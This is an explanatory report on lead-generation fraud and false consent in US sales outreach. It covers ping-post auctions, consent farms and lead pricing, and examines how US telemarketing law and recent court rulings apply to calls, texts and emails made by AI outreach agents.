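# Lead-generation fraud and false consent in AI sales outreach

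## What a sales lead is and how consent to be called is traded

A sales lead is a record of a possible customer, with contact details, that a business uses for its own selling or sells to someone else. Businesses called lead generators collect these records, mostly through web forms offering a quote, a loan or a list of jobs, and pass them to sellers or resellers. In the United States, a lead often comes with a record that the person agreed to receive sales calls. Buyers want that record because many automated sales calls are illegal without it.

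A fraudulent seller may make up a lead, pass off an old one as new, or collect it by deception. The record of consent can be false even when the name and number are real. These frauds existed before anyone used AI for sales, but they matter to AI now because companies have begun to give outreach to software agents that find, write to and phone people. An agent cannot tell from a database entry marked "consent: yes" alone whether the person agreed to be called.

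### From a search to a ringing phone

The top results in a search for health-insurance quotes often lead to sites that sell no insurance, according to *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (Vekaria, Demir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 25 search phrases through Google, checked 1,150 domains by hand and identified 105 sites that existed to collect health-insurance leads.

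Advertising steers many consumers to sites that collect leads. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave an example in its case against MediaAlpha, which runs a large online marketplace for leads. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that a search for "aca insurance" (the Affordable Care Act, or Obamacare) showed an advertisement for MediaAlpha's own site four places above HealthCare.gov, the real federal marketplace. The FTC announced that MediaAlpha had agreed to pay $45 million to settle the case, so no court ruled on the allegations.

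The man lands on a form that asks for his ZIP code, then his age, income and health conditions, and finally his phone number. On MediaAlpha's sites, the last button read "See Plans and Prices" or "See My Options". Small print next to it said that by submitting the form, the visitor agreed to marketing calls from the company and its partners, with automatic diallers and artificial voices, even if his number was on a do-not-call list. The partners' names were behind a hyperlink, and the FTC alleged that there could be thousands of them. On many such sites, a script from an outside firm also records the visit in a consent certificate, which the lead's seller can offer as proof that someone submitted the form.

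Once he presses the button, his answers become a lead that companies he doesn't see can buy and sell. The site's operator, called a "publisher", may sell it directly to an insurance agent. Often the lead goes first to an aggregator, a middleman that collects leads from many publishers and packages them for its clients. The FTC's *"Follow the Lead" Workshop* (2016), a staff paper, noted that aggregators also sell to other aggregators, and that some publishers run networks of smaller sites that feed them leads.

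Sellers commonly place a new lead through a ping-post auction. It works like this:

1. The seller sends possible buyers a partial record, the "ping". It might hold his ZIP code, his age and a health condition, but no name, address, email or phone number.
2. Each buyer's software checks the ping against its own rules, such as which states it serves and what it will pay, and returns a bid.
3. The seller sends the complete record, the "post", to the winner.

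Verisk's *5 Things You Need to Know About Buying on the Ping*, a data vendor's guide for insurers, warns buyers that they need systems able to make these decisions in a split second. Withholding the contact details keeps them from the losing bidders, but it also means that a buyer bids before it knows whose number it is buying and can check whether that person has already told it to stop calling.

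The winner then phones him. Many buyers use automatic diallers that connect a salesperson when somebody picks up. In tests by Vekaria and colleagues, half of all first calls came within two minutes of the form being submitted. If the seller has sold the lead to several buyers, they race to call him first. Internal MediaAlpha notes quoted by the FTC described consumers "feeling bombarded by all lead buyers trying to call them".

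### What the consent is for

The form has small print because of US telemarketing law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts automated and artificial-voice calls and lets the people who receive them sue for $500 per unlawful call. A court can raise that to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly.

The FTC has a separate telemarketing rule, the Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR). Government agencies do most of the enforcement, and penalties run up to $53,088 per violation, according to Legal 500's *FTC Staff Send Warning Letters To 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers* (2026). FTC staff sent the letters on October 29, 2026, to lead generators as well as companies that sell healthcare plans, but did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A lead generator can break the TSR without phoning anyone. After the MediaAlpha settlement, the FTC told businesses that a company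 violates the rule if it substantially helps a partner while knowing of the partner's violations or deliberately avoiding that knowledge.

The National Do Not Call Registry is a federal list where people enter their numbers to refuse most sales calls. The TSR and the TCPA rules restrict calls to numbers on it.

The right kind of consent lifts many of these restrictions, so companies can sell it. The FTC alleged that MediaAlpha told its buyers that the people in its leads had agreed to calls, including robocalls, even if their numbers were on the Registry. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in its statement *11th Circuit Order Vacates One-to-One Consent Rule* that lead generators sell consents to companies that resell them, and that the calls that follow are often about products the person never asked about.

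### What a lead costs and who gets paid

A lead's price depends mostly on its age and on how many buyers share it. A fresh lead is one offered in real time, while the person is still shopping. An aged lead is one a broker resells in bulk some time after the person filled in the form. The last row below comes from the FTC complaint. The other prices come from two platforms where Vekaria and colleagues signed up as buyers, QuoteWizard for fresh leads and Aged Lead Store for aged ones.

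| Kind of lead | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, shared | A new record that several buyers receive | From $4 |
| Fresh, exclusive | A new record for one buyer only | Up to $55 |
| Aged 3–30 days | A shared record | Up to $2 |
| Aged 31–85 days | A shared record | Up to $1 |
| Aged 86–365 days | A shared record | Up to $0.40 |
| Live call | A person already on the line | Over $100 in some cases |

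Exclusive leads can cost less than shared ones. The researchers bought 104 exclusive leads from a third platform, NextGen Leads, for $292.88, or less than $3 each, mostly through discount campaigns with names like "Late Night". Their shared leads from QuoteWizard had cost $5.60 each.

The shopper pays nothing. The companies that want to reach him pay, and the businesses that supply the lead each take a share. QuinStreet (2026), a listed company that finds customers for insurers and home-repair firms, reported that its clients typically pay when it delivers a click, a lead, a call, an application or a completed sale. QuinStreet pays publishers a share of revenue or a fixed sum per lead or per click. These payments and the cost of its operating staff took 88% of its revenue in the quarter to March 2026. MediaAlpha takes a fee when an outside supplier's lead sells on its platform. The FTC says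 about 119 million leads sold there in 2024 for roughly $1.5 billion, counting clicks on advertisements and live calls as well as contact records.

A publisher on a per-lead contract is therefore paid on delivery, before the buyer can call to find out whether the person exists and wants insurance. A publisher that misleads more visitors, or lets some bots through, has more leads to sell at almost no extra cost. Resale adds to this incentive. EverQuote's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report of an insurance marketplace, states that selling more referrals from each quote request could raise revenue "at limited marginal cost", provided that people kept buying policies at the same rate. This is an ordinary business plan, but a seller could also profit from reselling leads without regard to whether people buy policies.

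Buyers try to avoid paying for bad leads. Verisk advises them to track how many leads turn into conversations, quotes and sales, to flag duplicates and to negotiate refunds. Industry representatives said at the FTC's 2016 workshop that buyers were increasingly rejecting leads from deceptive marketing because people recruited that way rarely bought. If a client pays only for completed sales, the publisher earns nothing by submitting a made-up person.

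How well this works depends on whether the middleman wants to hear the complaint. One MediaAlpha buyer reported in 2022 that more than a fifth of the people it called had no interest in its Medicare plans and wanted grocery cards, stimulus cheques or free holidays that did not exist. The FTC alleged that MediaAlpha played the problem down. The leads came from one of MediaAlpha's largest suppliers, and an employee wrote in internal correspondence about "bad" traffic that a big supplier ultimately "drives the profits".

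Even a demanding buyer of leads mostly measures contact rates and sales rates, which show how often people answer and buy. These rates don't show whether people agreed to be called, because someone who never agreed may still answer and buy.

### Invented people, recycled requests and false consent

The trade in leads has honest uses. Shoppers can hear from several companies after filling in one form, and a study presented at the FTC's workshop found that mortgage lenders offered cheaper loans where they could sell applicants' information. The trade goes wrong in three ways, which harm different people and need different checks.

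**The person or the request is invented.** A bot, or a worker paid by a "click farm" to fill in forms, submits details that are made up or belong to someone who never visited the site. The buyer loses the price of the lead and the time spent chasing it. If the number belongs to a real person, that person gets sales calls they didn't ask for, and the caller cannot show consent. Nobody has a good figure for how common this is. Rich Kahn, chief executive of Anura, put fraud at up to 40% of leads on a podcast that Mondaq's *DROP* advertised, but Anura sells fraud-detection software and benefits from a high figure.

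A lead can also be partly invented. About 80% of the leads that Vekaria and colleagues bought from QuoteWizard listed the same height and weight, 65 inches and 175 pounds, although QuoteWizard's form never asked for either. When the researchers bought back the record of one of their own test profiles, those two values were wrong and everything else was right. All 200 records from Aged Lead Store had the same height, the same weight and the marital status "MARRIED". An insurer that used these fields to estimate a premium would be relying on made-up values and could overcharge the applicant.

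**A real request is recycled.** The man in Ohio did ask for quotes, once, in March. Selling his details again in June is legitimate if the buyer knows how old they are and his consent covers the call. It is wrong to sell the lead as fresh or exclusive when it is neither, or to use it for something he did not ask about. The FTC's 2016 paper describes how some aggregators sold "remnant" payday loan applications, which no lender wanted, to firms offering credit cards or debt relief. In the worst cases, the FTC alleged, applications reached companies that made no loans and took money from the applicants' bank accounts. The harm is usually less serious. The man keeps getting calls after he has found a policy, and each buyer has paid for the details of someone who stopped shopping weeks ago.

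**Some leads contain real contact details but false consent.** The name is right, the number works and the person did fill in a form, but they never agreed to calls from the companies now calling. The FTC uses the term "consent farm" for a website whose main purpose is to collect purported consent to telemarketing and sell it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that the operators of quick-jobs.com ran one. Job seekers entered their phone numbers because the page made this look like the only way to see the vacancies. Between August 2018 and September 2021, according to the complaint, the operators sold at least 46,562,557 leads to 37 clients for $3,875,758.

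That comes to about eight cents a lead. At this price hardly any buyer will pay to find out what the job-seeker thought he was agreeing to, yet the TCPA's $500 for a single unlawful call would buy about 6,000 such leads. The job-seeker is harmed first, and the company that phones him in good faith may be next, since the record it relies on as a defence does not prove he consented. Businesses receive unwanted calls too. The National Consumer Law Center reported that hundreds of small-business owners had complained to the federal telephone regulator about telemarketing, including an estate agent who had to answer every spam call in case it was a client.

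False consent is the hardest of these wrongs to detect from the record, because every field in it can be accurate. Each sale also adds another step between the caller and the page the person saw. "Consent laundering" here means the whole process of passing contact data through forms, resales or altered records until the calls look authorised, though the person never agreed to them.

### The jobs given to outreach agents

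An outreach agent is an AI system that finds, contacts or qualifies possible customers by taking a series of actions with tools such as web search, a customer database, an email account and a phone line. Qualifying means asking about need, budget and timing, so that human salespeople talk only to likely buyers. Companies give these agents work that junior sales staff used to do. An agent might search directories and company websites for owners of roofing firms in Texas, then fill in missing details such as job titles or mobile numbers, which sales teams call enrichment. It then writes to each owner and answers the replies. Some agents also phone people in a synthetic voice, so the TCPA's limits on artificial-voice calls apply.

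An agent that phones through a purchased list inherits any problems with the list. An agent that builds its own list of roofers has no consent to inherit, because the roofers never filled in a form. Enrichment can produce false leads even when no seller is dishonest. If the agent guesses an email address from the pattern of a colleague's, it may have invented a contact. If it adds a mobile number from a data broker to the record of someone who agreed only to be emailed, the number is real but the consent doesn't cover it.

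Damages add up quickly when software makes the calls. Under the TCPA, a thousand unlawful calls from one bad batch of leads would expose a company to $500,000 at the lower rate of $500 per call, or $1.5 million if a court found that it had knowingly broken the law.

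## Deciding what consent a call, text or email needs

US law has no single standard of consent for sales outreach. A company can email a stranger without any consent at all, but it may need his signature before phoning him in a synthetic voice. Whoever sets up an outreach agent can find the standard for a particular contact by answering six questions in order:

1. Will the agent call, text or email? Email has its own law, which is much looser.
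2. What technology will it use? The TCPA requires consent for calls with an automatic dialler or an artificial voice.
3. Is it selling something? Federal rules demand a stronger form of consent for marketing than for, say, an appointment reminder.
4. Is the number on the National Do Not Call Registry? If so, even a salesperson dialling by hand may need permission.
5. Where does the person live? Federal courts now disagree about what counts as consent, and some states have stricter laws of their own.
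6. Has the person already refused? A refusal cancels earlier consent, at least for messages of the same kind.

### Why a call in an AI voice needs consent

The TCPA bans calls to mobile phones "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person has consented or there is an emergency. An artificial voice therefore triggers the ban however the company dialled the number. The ban on calls to home lines covers only calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, according to the text quoted in a 2024 notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the TCPA.

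Few sales systems now count as automatic diallers, because in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited the term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that works through a list of bought leads usually falls outside that definition. An agent that phones fifty leads from a spreadsheet may therefore not be using an automatic dialler in the legal sense, but the company still needs consent for every call if the agent speaks in a generated voice.

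In a ruling released on February 8, 2024, the FCC (2024) confirmed that the limits on artificial voices cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. According to LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024), companies could until then plausibly argue that an AI able to hold a live conversation was equivalent to a human caller. The ruling ended that argument, at least for current technology. The restrictions apply even when a live agent controls the artificial voice so that it seems to be the agent speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

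The FCC ruling applies only to voices. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) pointed out that the ruling doesn't require consent for a text merely because AI wrote it. A salesperson who reads an AI-written script in her own voice is likewise making a human call.

### What the statute requires and what the FCC added

The consent that the TCPA requires is "prior express consent". The statute doesn't define the phrase, and it doesn't mention writing. In 2012 the FCC adopted a stricter standard for marketing calls that use an automatic dialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice, which it called prior express written consent. The current definition, which the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) restored to the rulebook, begins with "an agreement, in writing, bearing the signature of the person called". The agreement must also:

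- clearly authorise the seller to send advertisements or telemarketing messages with an automatic dialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice;
- include the phone number the seller may use;
- disclose, clearly and conspicuously, that the person is agreeing to such calls and doesn't have to agree in order to buy anything.

A web form can collect written consent because an electronic signature is enough if federal or state contract law recognises it. The same 2025 notice removed the one-to-one consent requirement, which a court had vacated before it took effect.

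For informational calls, such as appointment reminders, the FCC left the form of consent flexible. But its written-consent rule applies to any call that "includes or introduces an advertisement", so an agent that calls to confirm a roof inspection and then offers new gutters has made a marketing call. Because most of an outreach agent's calls are marketing from the start, the company would need a signature for nearly all of them under the FCC's rule, though some courts no longer enforce it.

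### The pest-control case

Radley Bradford gave his mobile number to Sovereign Pest Control, a Texas company, when he signed up for a service plan. He later said he gave it in case the company "needed to get in contact" with him. The company phoned him with recorded messages to schedule "renewal inspections", and he booked the inspections and renewed the plan four times. He then sued on behalf of himself and others, because he had never given written consent to what he considered marketing calls.

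He lost in the trial court and again, on February 25, 2026, in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX*, first considered what "express consent" meant when Congress passed the TCPA. The 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined it as consent given "either viva voce or in writing", and viva voce means by word of mouth. The court concluded that oral consent is enough under the statute for every kind of automated or recorded call, so it did not need to decide whether the inspection calls were marketing.

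The court's other conclusion, that Bradford had consented, is harder to reconcile with the dictionary definition. The same entry describes express consent as "requiring no inference or implication", and Bradford had only supplied a number and a general reason. Elrod relied on that reason, on later conversations in which Bradford confirmed that the company could call his mobile, and on the fact that he never objected or set a limit. Bradford's renewals supported the same reading. He argued that giving a number was only implied consent, but he raised the point too late, and the court rejected it anyway.

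A company that buys leads can't count on the same result. It usually has no contract, earlier conversations or renewals with the person it phones. Consent is a defence under the TCPA, so the company also has to prove it. *TCPA Reset* (Bond and Ricci, 2026) advises companies that rely on oral consent to document it carefully and in a form that someone else can verify. A recording of the conversation would be far easier to verify than a salesperson's note.

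The Fifth Circuit's ruling didn't strike down the FCC's rule, which still applies wherever courts have not disturbed it, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*. The court also didn't interpret the FTC's TSR, which requires a written agreement naming the seller for sales calls that deliver a prerecorded message. A company that relies on spoken consent may therefore defeat a private lawsuit in Texas but still be exposed to FTC action. It is less clear how far the TSR's requirement applies to AI callers, because it covers prerecorded messages and doesn't mention artificial voices. A company could argue that speech generated during the conversation is not prerecorded.

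### Why judges stopped deferring to the FCC

A few years earlier, Bradford would have had a much better chance. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was permissible. The Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

The one remaining obstacle in TCPA cases was the Hobbs Act, which sends challenges to FCC orders directly to the appeals courts. Many judges took this to mean that trial courts had to follow the FCC's interpretation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists seven federal appeals courts that had ruled this way, including the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland.

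The Supreme Court removed the obstacle in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* on June 20, 2025. A chiropractic practice had sued over unsolicited fax advertisements, and the FCC then ruled, at another company's request, that the TCPA did not cover faxes received through online services. The justices held by six votes to three that the agency's interpretation does not bind a trial court in such a lawsuit, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. The judge must interpret the statute while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". The FCC's view had favoured the sender of the faxes, so the end of deference helped the recipient in *McLaughlin*, but it has helped callers in the consent cases since then.

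### Whether consent must mention the machine

Two rulings from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland show how much judges now have to decide for themselves. The first is *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com* (2026). Deborah Bradley phoned DentalPlans in November 2018 to buy a dental discount plan. The representative asked whether the company could contact her with an automatic dialling system or a prerecorded message. When she asked what the calls would be for, the representative replied, "To keep you updated with any plan information," and Bradley agreed. After her plan expired, she received ten recorded "winback" calls in under three months urging her to buy again.

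In June 2024 the court let Bradley's case go forward as a class action because it treated the winback calls as marketing that needed written consent. In March 2026, after *McLaughlin*, it reversed itself. Congress had told the FCC to make rules that "implement" the TCPA. The judge contrasted this with a sex-offender registration law that authorised the Attorney General to "interpret and implement" it. He concluded that, without a similar power to interpret, the FCC could not turn "consent" into "written consent". Bradley pointed to a 2003 law that told the FCC to make its rules as consistent as possible with the FTC's, which require a written agreement. The judge answered that a duty to coordinate doesn't include a power to add requirements missing from the statute. He accepted that the FCC's position was reasonable, but thought it was not the best reading.

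Bradley argued that she had agreed to calls about her plan, not to sales calls. The court held that the difference didn't matter because Congress had distinguished calls by their technology, not their purpose, and she had agreed to the technology. This is a harsh result for someone who asked directly what the calls were for and got an answer that didn't mention sales. Maatman, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Maryland Federal District Court Finds That Oral Consent Is Sufficient*, reported that the court gave DentalPlans judgment without a trial and decertified the class. DentalPlans estimated that it had made winback calls to 57,240 former customers. At $500 for one unlawful call to each, it would have owed $28.6 million. Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026) observed that defendants in the Fifth Circuit were "no longer alone".

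*Smith v. ExamWorks*, decided in the same court on September 21, 2026, went further. ExamWorks used recorded calls to schedule medical examinations for people with claims at the insurer GEICO. Earlier in the case, ExamWorks had argued that Smith consented to its calls when he gave his number to GEICO (Faegre Drinker, 2024). Lead buyers often rely on a similar argument. In 2026 the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action. According to Mondaq's account, it also suggested that a person can give express consent simply by providing a number, and it read the statute to mean that people consent to the call, "not the use of the prerecorded voice".

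Suppose a woman tells a lead generator, "Yes, that company can ring me." The reasoning in *Smith* would allow an AI voice to make the call. The reasoning in *Bradley* suggests otherwise, because the court there relied on consent to automated calls in particular. *Smith* is the weaker guide for now, because the refusal to certify the class did not ultimately rest on the court's remarks about consent, and later judges may treat those remarks as non-binding. Neither decision binds other trial judges anyway. A company that uses an AI voice therefore has good reason to ask for consent to it explicitly.

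The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices can be challenged in the same way, since trial courts no longer have to follow it. But it is easier to defend than the written-consent rule, because the statute itself uses the word "artificial" and a computer-generated voice fits the ordinary meaning of that word.

### Registry numbers, texts and state law

The Registry's restrictions apply to human sales calls as well as automated ones. A company can still call someone who bought from it in the past 18 months or made an enquiry to it in the past three months, unless that person has asked it to stop. These exceptions cover only the company the person dealt with, so another company that buys the lead can't use them. Without an exception, the FCC's rules require signed, written permission. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expects the reasoning in *Bradford* to undermine the requirement that permission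 be in writing too, but advises caution until a court has ruled on it.

The law on texts is less settled. FCC rules extend the Do Not Call Registry's protections to texts, but Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2025) reported that a federal court in Florida found that the TCPA does not cover them. The separate consent requirement for automated messages applies to texts only if the sender uses an automatic dialler, because a text has no artificial or prerecorded voice. After *Facebook v. Duguid*, most systems that text people from a list do not count as automatic diallers.

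State law can bring back requirements that federal courts have removed. Florida requires prior express written consent for unsolicited sales calls and texts if the company uses an automated system to select and dial the numbers, or plays a recorded message. People can sue for $500 per violation. Oklahoma passed a similar law in 2022. Texas makes many telephone sellers register with the state, and since September 2025 it has counted sales texts as telephone solicitation.

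The law of the state where the person lives usually applies, but an agent may not know which state that is. People keep their mobile numbers when they move, so a Houston area code may belong to someone in Miami. An agent that applies the Texas standard based on the area code will sometimes call people in states with stricter rules.

### Email

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs marketing email, including email to businesses. The sender doesn't need consent in advance, but must use accurate sender details and an honest subject line, make clear that the message is an advertisement, and give a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender must act on an opt-out within ten business days. The Act overrides most state rules on marketing email, except those against falsehood and deception.

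If an email already breaks the law, the penalties can rise when the sender used software to generate possible addresses by combining names, letters or numbers. An agent that tries several versions of a roofer's name at his company's domain is doing something close to this.

### When someone says no

People can withdraw their consent to automated calls and texts. An FCC order known as FCC 26-67, in force since November 25, 2026, changed the rules for doing so. It replaced a 2024 rule that the FCC had postponed twice and that never took effect. Under that rule, one opt-out would have stopped all of a company's automated messages that require consent. A bank customer who opted out of payment reminders would have lost her fraud alerts as well. The draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), cited a survey in which 62% of respondents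 worried about losing messages from their bank in this way.

The scope of an opt-out now depends on the message that prompted it. All marketing counts as one category, so someone who replies "stop" to a text advertising roof repairs also opts out of the company's automated advertisements for gutters and solar panels. The opt-out extends to affiliated companies if the person would reasonably expect it to. When someone opts out of an informational message, the company is allowed to stop only that kind of message. Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) adds that opting out of marketing does not automatically end informational messages, or vice versa. For example, a customer who stops the advertisements can still receive appointment reminders.

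The order also lets companies decide how people must opt out. As the National Law Review sets out, a company may name one or more of three methods as the only valid ones:

- an automated voice or key-press option during the call;
- a text reply;
- a website or phone number for opt-outs.

A company that names a method for opting out must disclose it clearly on each call or in each text. If the method is a text reply, the company's system must accept all seven of these terms: stop, quit, end, revoke, opt out, cancel and unsubscribe. A company that names no method must still honour any reasonable request to opt out. In both cases, the company has at most ten business days to comply, and the FCC is considering a shorter limit.

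AI sales calls face stricter opt-out rules. Kelley Drye notes that a telemarketing call in an artificial voice must still offer an automated opt-out by voice or key press, so a company can't send the people it calls to a website instead.

If a company has named the seven terms as the only way to opt out, the order appears to let it ignore a woman who answers a marketing text with "please leave me alone". Ignoring her would be a poor use of an agent that can easily recognise what she means, and it would be legally risky. Telemarketers have a separate duty to honour do-not-call requests. FCC 26-67 is also an agency's interpretation of the TCPA, whose text contains no list of opt-out words. National Law Review's *How Will the FCC's New TCPA Rules Change Call and Text Opt-Outs?* warns that it is unclear how courts will apply the new rules, given recent limits on the FCC's authority. A judge who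 owes the FCC no deference could decide that her reply withdrew her consent.

### One lead in two states

A man with a leaking roof phones a home-repair referral service. The operator asks whether a particular roofing company may call him with offers, using an automated voice, and he says yes. The service records the conversation. He gives his mobile number and email address but signs nothing. His number is not on the Registry, and he has never told the company to stop. The company now wants to sell him a new roof.

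| Approach | If he lives in Texas | If he lives in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| AI voice call | His spoken yes is enough for the TCPA under *Bradford*. The FTC's rule may still require writing. | His spoken yes does not meet the FCC's written-consent rule. Florida law may require writing too. |
| Human call, dialled by hand | No prior consent needed. | No prior consent needed. |
| Text to his number from a list | No TCPA consent needed without an automatic dialler. | No TCPA consent needed without an automatic dialler, but Florida may require written consent if software selects and dials the number. |
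| Email | No prior consent needed. CAN-SPAM applies. | No prior consent needed. CAN-SPAM applies. |

The Florida answers are somewhat uncertain. Florida is in the Eleventh Circuit, which vacated the one-to-one consent rule on the ground that the TCPA requires only prior express consent. A judge there could well extend that reasoning to the writing requirement. Florida's own law would still apply, but it exempts calls a person has expressly requested, and the roofer might argue that the man's yes was a request. Both states also require many telephone sellers to register or hold a licence.

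If his number were on the Registry, the roofer would need his signed permission even for a human call in either state, unless a court extended *Bradford* to Registry numbers. The FCC would apply the same rule to the text. If he had replied "stop" to an earlier marketing text from the roofer, the roofer could no longer rely on his recorded yes for an AI sales call in Texas. The roofer could still email him until he opted out of emails too.

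## Whether one consent can cover many sellers

The man with the leaking roof agreed to calls from one roofing company, but a single click on a lead form such as MediaAlpha's authorises calls from a whole list of partners. The FCC tried to ban this in 2023, but a federal appeals court struck down the ban before it took effect.

### The lead generator loophole

The FCC's definition of written consent refers to "the seller" but doesn't state how many sellers one signature can cover, so lead generators treated every company on a partner list as a seller the person had authorised. The FCC called this the "lead generator loophole" and gave Assurance IQ, an insurance comparison website, as one example. According to the FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2024), visitors could see the partner companies only by following a link, and some appeared unrelated to insurance.

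Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, said that a shopper who gives a business her number "in a single click" also lets it share that number with hundreds or thousands of others, according to MediaPost's *Court Strikes Down FCC Lead-Gen Restrictions*. Drips, a lead generator, likewise told the FCC that one click could sign a person up to "thousands of businesses, related or not". A trade group called Responsible Enterprises Against Consumer Harassment said that a website might resell a lead hundreds of times and could keep selling it forever because written consent doesn't expire. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2024) quoted both comments in a court brief it filed with other consumer groups.

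In an extreme case from 2022, the FCC acted against Urth Access, which made automated calls about student loans. The company relied on consents from websites about other subjects, and a separate site listed more than 5,000 potential callers.

### What the FCC's rule required

The FCC adopted its rule on December 13, 2023. The first part, the one-to-one consent requirement, allowed a written agreement to authorise "no more than one identified seller". A shopper could still choose several companies but had to agree to each one separately. A form could have offered a separate tick box for each bank, but not a single box for "Bank A and Bank B".

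The second part limited the calls to subjects "logically and topically associated with the interaction that prompted the consent". In the FCC's example, consent given on a website for comparing car loans would not cover automated calls or texts about loan consolidation. The FCC declined to define "logically and topically" because it expected callers to keep to what consumers would clearly expect.

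Both parts applied only to calls and texts that needed written consent under the TCPA rules. Lead generators could still sell contact details, and buyers could still email people or have a salesperson dial them by hand. The FCC suggested that comparison sites could collect the new consent by listing sellers with a box beside each, linking to a seller's own form, or asking the shopper for consent after matching her with a company.

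### Struck down before it took effect

The rule was due to take effect on January 27, 2025. The Insurance Marketing Coalition, a group of more than twenty lead generators, lead buyers and other insurance businesses, had challenged it a year earlier, on the day it appeared in the Federal Register. On Friday, January 24, the FCC postponed the rule by up to a year. The FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2025) cited companies' worries about compliance costs and the risk of private lawsuits while the case was pending. About an hour later, according to the National Consumer Law Center, the Eleventh Circuit vacated the rule.

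Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eleventh Circuit Re-Opens TCPA Lead Generator Loophole* (2025) explains that the decision applied nationwide because the coalition had brought its challenge directly to an appeals court under the Hobbs Act.

The FCC had new leadership after the change of administration, so the National Consumers League and several small-business owners tried to join the case to defend the rule themselves, and asked the full Eleventh Circuit to reconsider. Attorneys general from 27 states and the District of Columbia backed them, as Kelley Drye's *State AGs Support Effort to Revive TCPA 1:1 Consent Rule* reported. On April 22 the court refused to let them join because they had applied too late, and dismissed their rehearing request as moot, according to NCLC's *Insurance Marketing Coalition Ltd. v. FCC* (2025). The court issued its mandate, the formal order that puts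 a judgment into effect, on April 30. On August 29, 2025, the FCC restored the earlier definition of written consent in its rules.

### How the court reasoned

The Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC* (2025) depended on what the TCPA means by "prior express consent" and on the FCC's power to "implement" the statute. Judge Elizabeth Branch used a dictionary to show that implementing something means carrying it into effect, not altering it. The FCC could therefore explain what consent was, but it couldn't reject something that already counted as consent. The FCC didn't claim that power, and argued instead that its new limits fit the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent."

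The court took that meaning from the common law, the principles judges have developed case by case, because its precedents held that Congress had written the common-law idea of consent into the TCPA. Under that idea, consent is a willingness for something to happen. It is "express" if the person states it "clearly and unmistakably", and "prior" if she does so before the call. This definition does not limit how many callers she can agree to at once.

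The court's main precedent was *Gorss Motels v. Safemark* (2019), a case about fax advertisements. Hotel owners had signed franchise agreements in which they accepted help with purchasing from the franchise company's affiliates. The Eleventh Circuit had held that this gave the affiliates permission to send faxes, even though the agreements defined "affiliates" only vaguely. The court reasoned that if that was express permission, a clear yes to several callers had to be express consent. Under the FCC's rule, such consent would have been invalid whatever the person had said, so the court held that the FCC had exceeded its power.

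The limit on subject matter failed for the same reason. If a visitor to a car-loan site had ticked a separate box asking for calls about loan consolidation, the rule would have invalidated her consent even though she had clearly stated what she wanted.

The FCC had conceded much of this. In its brief, it accepted that in "particular instances" it would be reasonable to find that a consumer had willingly agreed to marketing from "multiple named intermediaries". At oral argument, a judge described a consumer who ticks boxes for three mortgage companies and then a fourth box for a home-repair business. The FCC's lawyer agreed that the rule would cancel the fourth consent, and "absolutely" agreed that the statute would allow it if the rule didn't exist.

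Finally, the FCC argued that nobody should presume consumers agree voluntarily when one click covers many sellers. The court answered that a presumption about consumers in general doesn't settle whether a particular person agreed. It added that neither good policy nor the "particularly egregious facts" of Urth Access could give the FCC a power Congress had withheld. The court didn't decide whether the rule also violated the First Amendment or lacked enough evidence.

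After the FCC's concessions, the case against a blanket ban was strong, but the decision protects a typical lead form less than the result suggests. The court decided that a person can agree to calls from many sellers at once, but left open whether people who use any particular form have done so. It said that consent depends "heavily" on the facts of each case. A hotel owner who signs a franchise contract knows the franchise company and has reason to expect to hear from its suppliers, while someone who clicks "See My Options" on an insurance site may not know that the partner list exists.

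### Whether comparison sites need long lists

The Insurance Marketing Coalition said it supported reducing unwanted calls, but that the rule would limit consumers' choice and burden small businesses, according to its *Court Vacates FCC's New TCPA One-to-One and Logically and Topically Associated Rules*. Its argument rests on how comparison sites work. A shopper enters her details once, and the site's software then matches her with companies that want her business. In a ping-post auction, the buyer may not be determined until after she submits her details. The site would have to show her the matches before asking her to approve each company, and the coalition argued that many shoppers wouldn't wait for another page to load.

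Others defended long lists. The Professional Associations for Customer Engagement, a trade body for callers, told the FCC that 1,000 companies might sound like too many, but markets such as insurance had hundreds of relevant companies selling different products. Connection Holdings, which sells leads to small solar installers, thought 5,000 partners were too many but hundreds were right, because it covered more than 20,000 ZIP codes. LendingTree, a loan comparison company, warned that small businesses would lose out to national brands. That could well happen if shoppers picked familiar names from a list.

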